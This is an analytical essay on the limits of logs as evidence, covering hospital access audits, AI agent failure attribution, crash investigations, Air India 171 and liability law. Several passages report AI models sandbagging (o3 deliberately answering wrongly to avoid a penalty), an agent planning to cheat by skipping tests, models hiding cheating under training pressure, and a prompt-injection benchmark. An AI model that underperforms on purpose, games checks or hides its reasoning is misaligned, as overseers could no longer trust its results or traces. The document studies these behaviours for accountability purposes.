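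Every override should be reviewed afterwards, but there are too many here for that to be practical. A reviewer who spent five minutes on just one exceptional access for each of 50,000 records would need more than 4,000 hours, or over two years of full-time work. The reasons staff had entered were little help, because many were preset or uninformative. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that auditing the log for misuse was infeasible. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, which simulated a fictional hospital system, reached a similar conclusion for a large hospital and added that checking even a few per cent of the entries would be a very large job.

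Frequent exceptions also hide misuse, because a snoop's use of an override stands out when few people use it but not when nearly half the staff do.

Røstad and Edsberg still found another use for the log. They took the informative reasons some staff had given as starting points for working out how the system could meet the same needs without an exception. If doctors in one department keep overriding the limits to read referrals from another, the access rule is probably wrong. Fixing it would save the doctors time and leave fewer exceptions to review.

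A computer can also do part of the review. In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) worked with the University of Michigan Health System, whose record system logged more than 4 million entries in one week. Hospitals commonly checked such logs only after a complaint or when the patient was famous. Fabbri and LeFevre instead used a computer to search the rest of the hospital's database for a reason for each access.

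Their program searches for a path from the patient to the employee who opened the record. If Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, the appointment explains why he opened her file. If Bob had an appointment with Dr Mike, who works in the same department as Dr Dave, that explains why Dr Dave opened Bob's file. An administrator can write such patterns by hand, or the program can find the common ones itself.

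The method explained more than 94% of accesses in a log of over 4.5 million. That could leave as many as 270,000 unexplained, and it would be a mistake to treat them all as misuse, because hospital databases omit many ordinary facts. The Michigan database did not record which nurses worked with which doctors, so Fabbri and LeFevre had to infer working groups to explain more of the accesses. The same caution applies to the ward with 93 unexplained emergencies.

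An explained access is not necessarily proper either. An appointment shows a connection between doctor and patient, but not that the doctor needed to read a particular page. Another sample explanation is that the same employee had opened the record before. That makes sense for a doctor following a patient's progress, but it would also explain a repeat access by an employee who had no proper reason to open the record the first time.

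Patients can help, since they know things about the people around them that aren't in a database. Norway's public health portal lets people see who has viewed their health data, when and for what stated reason, with a delay of about a week, according to Helsenorge's *How health data about you is shared*. A patient may recognise the name of a neighbour or a former husband that would mean nothing to a hospital auditor. However, Fabbri and LeFevre point out that these lists can be long and full of strangers who had good reason to look, such as the radiologist who read an X-ray.

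### Language models that rank instructions wrongly

A language model that handles a conflict between instructions may itself rank them wrongly. A tester has to distinguish this error from an inability to do the task. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* does so by running each task twice, first with only the higher-priority instruction and then with a contradictory lower-priority instruction added. The drop in performance between the two runs measures the effect of the conflict. The test also varies the languages of the two instructions, in case a model follows the lower-priority instruction more often in some languages than in others.

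An auditor who has only a log sees only the run in which the user's request conflicted with the agent's instructions. If an agent was supposed to answer in formal French but answered in slangy English after the user asked for it, the agent may have given the user's request priority, or its French may be poor. Rerunning the task without the user's request would help the auditor tell which.

Current models do not all rank instructions in the intended order. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts between system prompts and user instructions. Some tended to follow the system prompt, some tended to follow the user, and in others the source of an instruction made no difference. In the Gemma 4 family, larger models gave more weight to the system prompt. The conflicts were about format, wording and style, so these results may not apply to instructions about safety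 or confidential data.

When the system prompt and the user conflicted, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, usually obeyed the user. The researchers could predict from the model's internal activity which instruction it would follow, and they could change the outcome by altering that activity. In a trial on four conflicts, doing so raised the rate at which the model followed the system prompt from 13% to 53%. A log of inputs and outputs would show that the model followed the wrong instruction, but it would not record the internal activity.

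Tests also differ from agents' actual work. According to *IH-Benchmark*, an earlier test called IHEval includes conflicts with the output of tools, but it supplies the tool calls in advance, so the model doesn't choose a tool, run it and deal with the result. Logs from agents in actual use could fill this gap if they record both the instruction the agent followed and the one it overrode.

No person could read all those logs, so a company would probably ask another language model to judge them. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tested models as judges of whether a reply had followed its instructions. When the system prompt and the user disagreed, the judges tended to prefer the reply that obeyed the user and violated the system prompt. On examples drawn from IHEval, where such conflicts are frequent, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing, even though the examples were simple, with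 at most two turns of dialogue and three constraints. A judge with this bias would approve many of the replies that an audit of priority rules is supposed to catch.

An auditor can check some rules with an ordinary program instead of using a model as judge. A program can test whether a reply is in capitals or a refund exceeds £100, and *How Language Models Choose Sides* used rules about form for this reason. For rules that no program can check, people would still have to read a sample of the replies.

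## What a log can and cannot show about causes

A hospital robot's log may accurately show that the emergency rule applied to a delivery that was next in the queue anyway. The robot would have made the same trip at the same time without the rule. Calling the rule the cause implies that something different would have happened without it. A log records only what did happen, so an investigator needs other evidence to establish what would have happened otherwise.

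### What makes one event the cause of another

Under the simplest counterfactual test, A caused B if B would not have happened without A. *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (Kacianka, Kelbert and Pretschner, 2016) applies this test by combining the log with two models. The system model describes how the machine should behave, and the world model describes its surroundings, including the laws of motion, the weather and the boundaries of restricted airspace.

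The main example is a drone that has entered restricted airspace. In one invented log, the pilot keeps sending the command "go left" and the drone keeps going left. In another, the pilot sends the command once and nothing more, but the drone keeps going left until it crosses the boundary.

The second log seems to clear the pilot, but only because the system model specifies that this drone should hover when it receives no commands. If the manufacturer had built it to hold its last course until it received a new command, the same log would implicate the pilot, who sent the drone left and never stopped it.

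Clearing the pilot still leaves several possible causes. Kacianka and colleagues mention a faulty remote control, a faulty component, wrong location data and an attacker who injected commands. A strong wind could also have moved the drone. To choose between them, the investigator needs to know how each would have affected the drone, and the list of commands doesn't contain that information.

Knowledge of the surroundings can also help explain an uninformative log entry. Kacianka and colleagues describe a cleaning robot whose log records little more than three bumps, at 35, 70 and 90 seconds. The robot needs 30 seconds to cross the room and five to turn round, so the third bump came 15 seconds into a crossing, where there was no wall. If the owner comes home to a broken vase, the robot probably hit it. The robot may instead have bumped into a cat, which then knocked over the vase, but the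 owner can rule this out if they know that no cat could have got in.

The simple test fails when two events would each have been enough to cause the outcome. If two riflemen shoot a prisoner at the same moment, he would still have died if only one of them had fired, so by this test neither shot killed him. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a more elaborate definition for such cases. Roughly, the first shot counts as a cause if it would have made a difference had the second man held his fire. An investigator may need the same definition when an AI agent emails a customer list to a stranger on the day a misconfigured website publishes the list.

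### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the system's data:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of the woman | Predicted path |
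|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
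| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the situation met the software's definition of an emergency, but the software withheld braking for the next second. It then sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, with the car travelling at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact. Because of a communication delay between components, it is unclear whether the slowdown had begun before she took over.

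These data show that the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and did not brake for her, but they do not show why. The system reported no faults, and the explanation lies in how Uber designed the software. It made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, so it never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever its classification of her changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, and so lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. Uber had added the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that would avoid the collision, not merely to make it less severe.

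Other records showed what the operator was doing. Video from inside the car shows her looking down about six seconds before impact and up again about one second before. According to her phone records, she was streaming a television show. The forward-facing camera's video could have misled investigators in the operator's favour, because the woman who was hit becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. NTSB investigators visited the site at the same time of night and found that visibility was considerably better than it appeared in the video. They concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

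The car also had Volvo's own automatic braking, which was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving. No log could show what the braking would have done, so Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly.

A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures shows how much such answers depend on the alternative the investigator chooses. At 1.2 seconds the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. A car that starts at speed u and brakes at a constant rate a over a distance d ends at speed v, where

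v² = u² − 2ad

Uber's software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared. At that rate the car would have reached the woman at 17 or 18 mph. Tempe police calculated that the car could brake on this road at about 9 metres per second squared, which would have stopped it in just under 21 metres, barely short of her. Both results assume that the brakes reach full force at once. With a delay of a tenth of a second, the car would have reached her even at the higher rate. Uber's software also limited how fast the braking could build up, and with that limit in place the car would still have been travelling at more than 30 mph when it reached her.

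Removing only the one-second pause would have changed the speed at impact much less than removing both the pause and the braking limits. An investigator who says the pause caused the woman's death has to specify what the car would have done instead of pausing. A slower car might also have given her time to walk clear, as happened in most of Volvo's simulations.

The NTSB also found that Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely checked its recordings of how operators behaved. An investigator could not have learned either fact from the car's record of the last six seconds before the crash.

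### Reading causes from agents' logs

An AI agent's log is mostly text, so a language model can read it and name a cause. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They collected logs of failed tasks from 127 systems in which several agents work together, such as one that browses the web and one that reads files. For each of 184 failures, three human experts agreed on the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. The experts spent 84 hours labeling, or about 27 minutes per failure, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels.

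GPT-4o then read the same logs. It named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once, compared with about 21% for random guesses. It did best at finding the decisive step when it read one step at a time, but was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for random guesses. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, its accuracy in finding the step fell almost to zero.

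Newer models do much better, but even the best often pick the wrong step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for several on the same benchmark. GPT-5.6 Terra did best on the short logs, which average nine steps, finding the decisive step in 52% of them. Opus 4.8 did best on the long logs, which average 29 steps, finding it in 39%. Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the long logs. The gain since 2025 is probably real, though the percentages suggest that the study used only about 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so a single long log would change a score by nearly four points.

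These scores measure agreement with experts who had also only read the logs. Zhang and colleagues define the decisive step by what would have happened if the agent had acted correctly, but they did not rerun the systems to find out. Their definition also assumes that the agents act correctly after the corrected step, so, read literally, it makes the first mistake decisive even if that mistake was harmless.

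Models can be more useful for finding patterns across many logs. All three reading methods that Zhang and colleagues tried correctly identified which agent in one well-known system made the most decisive errors. This result could help an engineer decide which agent to improve first, but it would be little help to a customer who wants to know why a particular booking went wrong.

Someone reading a log can answer some questions about an agent's conduct without a counterfactual. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, point out that an agent that appears to have fixed a bug may have copied the fix from the project's version history. The log can show the copying, but finding out whether the agent could have fixed the bug without the history takes another run with the history removed. Kirgis and colleagues also studied logs from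 a test of airline customer service. They found that errors and ambiguities in the test had caused it to understate by nearly 50% how consistently the agents succeeded. They argue that reading logs is necessary for a trustworthy evaluation, but do not claim that it is sufficient.

### Causes and coincidences

Reading more logs does not establish whether an event caused a failure or only coincided with it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can tell the two apart from finished logs alone. They cite a study that sorted failures of multi-agent systems into 14 types, including failure to verify results, and reported that verification failures were also frequent in successful runs.

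Pakhomov and Nijkamp's analysis of a safety benchmark shows how a large percentage can mislead. The benchmark hides malicious instructions in material that an agent reads. About 85% of the successful attacks arrived in responses from services the agent used. This doesn't show that service responses are the most dangerous source, because about 85% of the tasks they could classify used that route. After adjusting for the type of attack and the behaviour it aimed at, they estimated that the odds of success were 1.15 times as high for service responses as for local files. The uncertainty ran from 0.63 to 2.02, so either route could be the more dangerous.

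An investigator can separate causes from coincidences by restoring the system to the moment before the suspect step, changing that step and letting the agent continue. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report what such experiments have found. In one, coding agents working through a series of bugs fixed 58.9% when each bug came with a clean copy of the code, but only 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier changes. In another, researchers took a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning and presented it, word for word, as coming from a user or a tool. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claim rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. Someone reading a log would see the claim's supposed source but could hardly guess how much it affected the chance of a correction.

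Some reruns are poor tests of what caused a failure. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step in a failed run, reruns everything after it and counts the step as a cause if at least one of several replacements leads to success. If the agent's behaviour varies, some of those successes will be due to luck. An agent that succeeds in 20% of reruns whatever happens at that step has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

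Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, avoids this by comparing how often the agent fails with and without the change. Shah notes that the step that carries out a harmful action is usually not the one that decided on it. If an agent issues a refund it should have refused, the refund is the most noticeable entry in the log, but the agent may have misread the refund policy ten steps earlier. The method also divides responsibility between steps that matter in combination. Shah has validated it only on artificial examples. In one with a known answer, it assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two steps that interacted and about zero to the third.

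Even a perfect experiment may leave the cause of a single incident uncertain. Suppose an agent fails in 80 of 100 runs with the suspect step in place and in 30 of 100 with the step corrected. The step clearly makes failure more likely. Suppose also that if the first 100 runs were repeated exactly, with only the step corrected, 30 would still fail. If all 30 were among the original 80 failures, the correction would have prevented the other 50. If 20 of the 30 had originally succeeded, it would have prevented 70. The probability that the step made the difference in any one failure is therefore between 50/80 and 70/80, or about 63% to 88%. A million runs would make the two failure rates more precise but would not show where in this range the probability lies.

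### Reasoning traces as evidence

A model's reasoning trace gives its reasons in plain language, but it may leave out what caused the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested for such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was probably the cause. In such cases Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its trace only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. In the other traces, the models argued for the answer on other grounds.

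The trace alone would have suggested the wrong explanation, but the full log also contains the prompt, including the hint, so an investigator could rerun the question without it.

Zheng and colleagues also found that a model's internal activity can contain useful information that is missing from its answers. They trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to find the decisive step of a failed run from a small model's internal activity. With the model Qwen 7B, the probe found the step in 48% of the short logs, whereas the model's own answers were right at most 14% of the time. Part of the difference may come from training, since only the probe learned from labelled examples.

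Traces can still reveal things that no other entry would. Kirgis and colleagues write that an agent's intentions often appear in its reasoning before its actions. They cite a trace in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should deliberately answer physics questions incorrectly, because doing too well would bring a penalty. A tester who saw only the wrong answers would have concluded that the model was bad at physics. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose trace contained a plan to cheat in an evaluation by skipping tests of its code.

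The hint experiment may also make traces look less informative than they are for long tasks. A model can follow a professor's opinion without writing anything down. It is much harder to plan a 20-step fraud that way, so more of the plan is likely to appear in the trace.

If a trace contains a plan to cheat and the model then cheats, the trace is strong evidence against the model, but the absence of a plan is only weak evidence of innocence. A plan in the trace may also have had no effect, since o3 considered underperforming in one case and then answered honestly. If an investigator can rerun the model, the best test is to delete the stated reason from the trace, let the model continue from there and see whether it still acts the same way.

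Training can make traces less informative. Ezell and colleagues describe research in which penalising models for writing about cheating led them to hide the behaviour. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the traces of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become less useful for monitoring. Investigators therefore can't assume that traces from a new model are as revealing as those from its predecessors.

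### Why a replay can fail

All these reruns require restoring the system as it was, with the versions and settings that Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to include. The settings include the random seed, which is the number that starts the sequence of random choices, and the temperature, which controls how much the model's output varies. If the log omits the temperature, investigators can try several values, but they won't know which result applies to the incident.

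The outside world may have changed too. A web page may have new text, or a flight may have sold out. Investigators also can't let the agent send the email or issue the refund again, so they need simulated tools that respond as the real ones did. This works until the changed step leads the agent to make a request it didn't make in the original run. The log contains no response to that request, so the investigators have to invent one.

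A provider may also have retired the model. An organisation that runs an open model can keep a copy, but the customer of a hosted model depends on the provider to keep one. Ezell and colleagues propose giving investigators secure access to the same model version in the same software environment, which is possible only if the developer has kept both.

Even the same model with the same settings can give different answers to the same prompt, because of how computers add. They round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Servers process many users' requests together, and the mix of requests can change the order of the additions. The differences are tiny, but they can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely to come next. Everything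 the model writes after that may then be different.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed that a replay can differ from the original run even when no language model is involved. They saved a test environment for agents at 24 points and had a fixed program make all the decisions. Tools in this environment fail at random, at a rate the researchers can set. They restored each saved state with its original random seed and compared the replay with the original run. With a 5% failure rate, the replay differed at nine of the 24 points, and with a 20% rate, it differed at 20 of them.

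The saved files were identical to the originals but did not include the current position in the sequence of random numbers. The original run had already used some of the sequence, whereas the restored copies started from the beginning. Comparing copies would not have revealed the error, because all five copies of each state agreed with one another. Comparing final scores would not have revealed it either, because they matched the original's every time. Once the researchers also saved the position, every replay matched.

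Investigators should therefore replay the unaltered run first and check it against the log step by step. If it doesn't match, they can't tell whether a later difference comes from the step they changed or from the replay itself. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to report the rate of agreement, and found no existing method that does. Exact replay may be impossible for hosted models. Investigators then have to run the original and altered versions many times and compare failure rates, which leaves the cause of any single incident uncertain.

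### Questions that one run cannot answer

Even a complete, accurate and replayable log may not show how a system behaves across runs. Computer scientists call properties that involve multiple runs hyperproperties. Suppose a bank's agent refuses a woman a loan because her income is below £30,000. The log contains her application, the rule and the decision, but it cannot show whether the agent would have lent to a man with the same income.

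Equal treatment could mean that the agent would have given her the same answer if she had been a man. To test this, an investigator can change the sex on her application and rerun the agent, several times if its answers vary. The investigator also has to decide whether to change details that hint at her sex, such as her first name or a career break. The result depends on that decision, much as the calculation for the Tempe crash depended on the choice of braking limits.

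Equal treatment could also mean that the agent refuses women and men equally often. Checking this takes many logs. If the agent refuses 22% of women and 20% of men, an auditor needs about 6,500 applications from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using the usual 5% threshold for false alarms. The applications also have to record each person's sex. If the auditor finds a difference, they still need to work out its cause, which may be that the women and men differ in income or debt.

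Whether an agent keeps a secret can depend on several runs in the same way. A clinic's agent might write "The doctor will call you" to patients with bad test results and "Your results are ready" to everyone else. Someone who sees only one of these messages learns nothing from it, but anyone who has seen enough of both can work out what a neighbour's message means.

To answer questions like these, investigators need logs of ordinary runs as well as failures. If a lender deletes its routine logs after 30 days and keeps only those from reported incidents, it will have records of the loan refusals people complained about but not of the loans it granted to similar applicants.

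## What a log can and cannot show about responsibility

A person can cause harm without being at fault. If a pharmacy mislabels a drug and a nurse injects it, the injection harms the patient, but the nurse may have done nothing wrong. Before blaming anyone, an investigator has to find out who acted, what they knew, what they intended and what they were obliged to do. A log can often show who acted and can provide evidence of what they knew and intended, but it can't show what they were obliged to do, because duties come from laws, contracts and policies.

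### One email and four questions

In Zhao's example of the email to a press address, the agent's log records that a user called Alvarez confirmed the action in the chat window. Zhao concludes only that the interface logged a confirmation under Alvarez's account, since somebody else may have used an unlocked computer. The firm could reduce this doubt by requiring a fingerprint for each approval, so better logging can help considerably in establishing who acted.

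Knowledge is harder to establish. The log could store the confirmation screen. If the screen showed the press address, Alvarez had a chance to notice it, but if it showed only "Send the summary?", Alvarez may not have known where the email was going. Neither version shows what Alvarez understood, and according to Zhao, even a complete set of records cannot show that. Courts often avoid this problem by asking what a person should have known, but that is partly a question about duty.

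Investigators usually infer intention from conduct, and a log is better evidence of intention when the person had to overcome an obstacle. A single click could be a slip, a misunderstanding or a deliberate leak. If a guardrail had blocked the file four times, and Alvarez had renamed it and tried again each time, a slip would be a poor explanation.

The firm's policy imposes a duty only for emails with attachments. If Alvarez had asked the agent to paste the same text into the body of the email, the policy would not have applied. An auditor can see the attachment in the log but has to read the policy to know that it matters. The firm could store the policy's version number with each entry, which would identify the rule in force at the time but not show whether the rule was good enough. A firm that required no approvals could follow its own policy and still break data protection law.

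### Air India flight 171

On 12 June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 crashed shortly after taking off from Ahmedabad for London, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) published a preliminary report a month later. Fortune (2025) quotes its main finding, that the switches controlling the fuel supply to the two engines moved from "run" to "cutoff" one second apart. On the voice recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other replies that he did not.

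The fuel switches on Air India Flight 171 moved to cutoff about three seconds after takeoff, according to Hindustan Times' *Why did AI 171's fuel switches move to cutoff?* (2026). The crew had moved both switches back within 10 to 14 seconds, and the engines began to restart, but the aircraft was too low to recover.

The recorders showed when the switches moved but not what moved them. The preliminary report left open whether the cause was a person, a mechanical failure or an electronic fault, so there is no published answer to who acted, if anyone did. The report did not identify which pilot made which remark. The denial could sound the same whether it was true, mistaken or false, so Hindustan Times gives it too much weight in suggesting that the exchange points towards an unintentional cutoff.

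A cockpit camera would probably have shown whether a hand moved the switches. It could not have shown why.

The AAIB has looked beyond the recorders for the answer. Its investigators interviewed other Air India 787 pilots and people who had flown with the two men, according to The Indian Express' *Air India crash* (2026). By late July 2026 they had run four simulation tests, according to the government's lawyer, whose statement to the Supreme Court is reported in The Pioneer's *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed* (2026). They had also carried out a "psychological autopsy", which usually means reconstructing a dead person's state of mind from interviews and personal records.

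Others want the aircraft examined more closely. The Federation of Indian Pilots has asked the AAIB to examine an electrical failure and fire on the same aircraft in January 2022, though it does not claim they caused the crash. In February 2026, the pilot of another Air India 787 reported a possible defect in a fuel switch's lock. The manufacturer examined that switch and found nothing abnormal, according to Hindustan Times' *No abnormality found in fuel control switch of Boeing 787 fleet* (2026), while an inspection of the whole control module continued. Because the switch came from a different aircraft, the result is weak evidence about flight 171.

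On 18 November 2026 the government told the Supreme Court that the investigation had reached its final stage (NDTV Profit, *Air India Crash Probe Nears End, Centre Tells Supreme Court*, 2026). The AAIB had expected a draft report in October. Nobody has set a date for the final report, according to Eastern Eye's *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022* (2026), and the AAIB says that only the final report will establish what happened, how and why.

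Knowing the mechanical cause of a crash would not settle whether anyone had failed in a duty. In 2018 the FAA warned that some Boeing 737s had fuel switches with the locking feature disengaged, and that other models, including the 787, could have the same problem. It recommended inspections but did not require them. If a disengaged lock had contributed to a crash, flight data could not show whether an airline that skipped the inspection was at fault. That would depend on whether a careful airline should treat such a recommendation as optional.

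### Responsibility gaps

Somebody may know the missing facts about flight 171, or may yet discover them. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines create a deeper problem. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does, but Matthias wrote that this is fair only if that person knows enough about the machine's behaviour and has enough control over it. A machine that changes its own behaviour through experience can act in ways its maker could neither predict nor control. Society must then either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of what they do.

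A better log would not remove this gap, because Matthias's argument depends on what the maker could have predicted, and a log shows what happened afterwards. But a log can show that a supposed gap never existed. If an agent's logs from March contain the same behaviour that caused harm in June, the developer could have predicted the harm by June. Each recorded incident also makes similar ones easier to foresee, so the excuse that the harm was unpredictable becomes weaker with time, at least for a developer with a duty to read the logs.

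Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that Matthias's gap is really several, with different causes. A better log would help with some more than others:

| Gap | What is missing | Would a better log help? |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody whom others can fairly blame | Only if somebody was at fault and the evidence was missing |
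| Moral accountability | Somebody who understands the decision and can explain it to those affected | Partly, because a person still has to make sense of the log |
| Public accountability | An explanation that citizens can obtain from public bodies | Yes, if citizens or someone acting for them can see it |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able to carry it out | Only indirectly, by teaching them about past failures |

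Suppose a council uses an AI system to decide who gets home care, and an elderly man loses his. A complete log could show which facts about him the system used and which official approved the result. If the council gives him the log, he can challenge a wrong fact. But the official may have approved a score without knowing what produced it, in which case they still could not explain the decision to him. The log also would not give the official the time or training to question the next score. The log could even do harm if the council decides that officials need not check decisions closely because the system records everything.

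In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a human operator who gets most of the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. She compared the operator to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers rather than the operator.

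One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots reacted wrongly. Automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude. Searchers found both recorders two years later. The data showed the pilots' mistakes in detail, but investigators had to learn about their training from other sources.

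A more detailed log can worsen a moral crumple zone if the extra detail is all about the operator. After the Tempe crash, the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation, while Uber faced no criminal charges. That contrast does not make her blameless, since she had been looking away from the road. To judge an operator fairly, an investigator needs to know what the machine showed them, how much time they had and whether they could have stopped the machine. The investigator also needs to know what the employer decided about staffing, training and design, usually before the log began.

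### Assigning duties in advance

In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), the philosopher of technology Deborah Johnson replied to the argument about responsibility gaps. She argued that whether a gap arises depends on how people decide to arrange responsibility, and not simply on how complicated the machine is. People can decide before deployment who must do what.

A hospital that buys delivery robots could require the manufacturer to test every software update, a technician to check the emergency stop each morning, and a porter to answer a stuck robot's call within two minutes. If a robot blocks a corridor and delays a resuscitation team, the log can show whether the porter received the call and how long the response took. Specific duties like these make a log much more useful for assigning responsibility, because an investigator can compare the record with what each party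 was required to do.

A patient could still die even if everybody performed their duties. Nobody would be to blame, and Matthias could say that this is exactly the gap he describes. But a gap in blame is troubling mainly when somebody should have had a duty and did not. People accept some accidents without a culprit. If a patient dies from a side effect that no trial could have found, few would insist that somebody deserves punishment, and the hospital or its insurer can still compensate the family.

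Assigning duties works only if the assignment is fair. A developer that writes its own duties can make them so easy that it never breaches them. It can also require a clerk to "verify" 3,000 decisions a day, which nobody could do properly. The log would then show that the clerk had failed in that duty, and the contract would have made the clerk a moral crumple zone.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible for how an authorised self-driving car drives. The person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. That immunity ends when they take over or when the time allowed for a handover runs out. The government aims to have the scheme working in 2027. To divide responsibility this way, courts will need to know who was in control at any given moment.

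### A recorder of who was driving

UN Regulation 157 already requires a record of this for automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on motorways while the driver attends to something else. The regulation entered into force in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, and an amendment in force since January 2023 allows speeds up to 130 km/h. The United States does not apply the regulation.

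The recorder logs when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or fails. It also logs when the driver overrides the system by steering, braking or accelerating. Each entry has a date and a time to the second. The recorder does not have to store speed or camera images, so investigators need other equipment for those.

Consider this invented record of a crash:

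| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:21:40 | System asks driver to take over, unplanned event |
| 14:21:47 | Driver overrides system by steering |
| 14:21:48 | System detects collision |

The driver was in control when the car crashed but had been steering for only about a second, so control at that moment does not settle who was responsible. The regulation allows drivers time to respond. After the system signals them to take over, it must keep driving and normally wait at least ten seconds before it starts bringing the car to a stop. This driver took seven seconds, and the manufacturer's system had control for almost all the time in which anybody could have prevented the crash.

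The timestamps are also too coarse to settle a close case, because the regulation requires accuracy only to within a second. If the car in Tempe had carried such a recorder, the log could have shown a human takeover followed by a collision without showing that only 0.02 seconds separated them. The recorder was built to show who was in control, and a court must still decide what that person could and should have done.

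### When a company withholds the record

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive addresses cases where evidence exists but the injured person does not have it. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products remain under the 1985 directive.

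An injured person normally has to prove the damage, a defect in the product and a causal link between them. Proving a defect may require logs that only the manufacturer has. Under the new directive, the claimant first presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, with trade secrets protected. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court must presume the product was defective, though the manufacturer can still try to prove otherwise.

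Even if a court presumes a defect, the claimant still has to show causation. A separate presumption helps with this if the damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes. If this law had governed *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs could have asked for a presumption of defect when Tesla did not produce the crash file, but they would first have needed reason to believe that Tesla had it.

The directive's duty to disclose covers only evidence at the manufacturer's disposal, so a company that never recorded an event has no log of it to disclose. An expert group advising the European Commission proposed a stronger rule in 2019. Under it, where requiring logging was appropriate, courts would have presumed whatever the missing log data could have proved. The directive has no such general rule, but it lets courts presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively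 difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

The directive also answers Matthias where compensation is concerned. Manufacturers are liable for defects even without fault, and the preamble states that those who design products able to develop unexpected behaviour remain liable for the harm it causes. They have a defence if no one could have discovered the defect with the science of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage, which exclude loss of data used for professional purposes. The company whose coding agent deleted its live database would therefore have to rely on its contract.

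### Learning and blame

Courts want records to decide who should pay or face punishment. Aviation investigators use them to prevent further accidents, and not to assign blame or liability, under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on international civil aviation. Outlook India's *Can't Share Cockpit Voice Recordings* reports that the AAIB relied on this principle when it opposed releasing flight 171's recordings. India's rules forbid releasing cockpit audio to the public. They also protect transcripts and witness statements, but let the central government decide that disclosure is necessary, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI-171 crash*.

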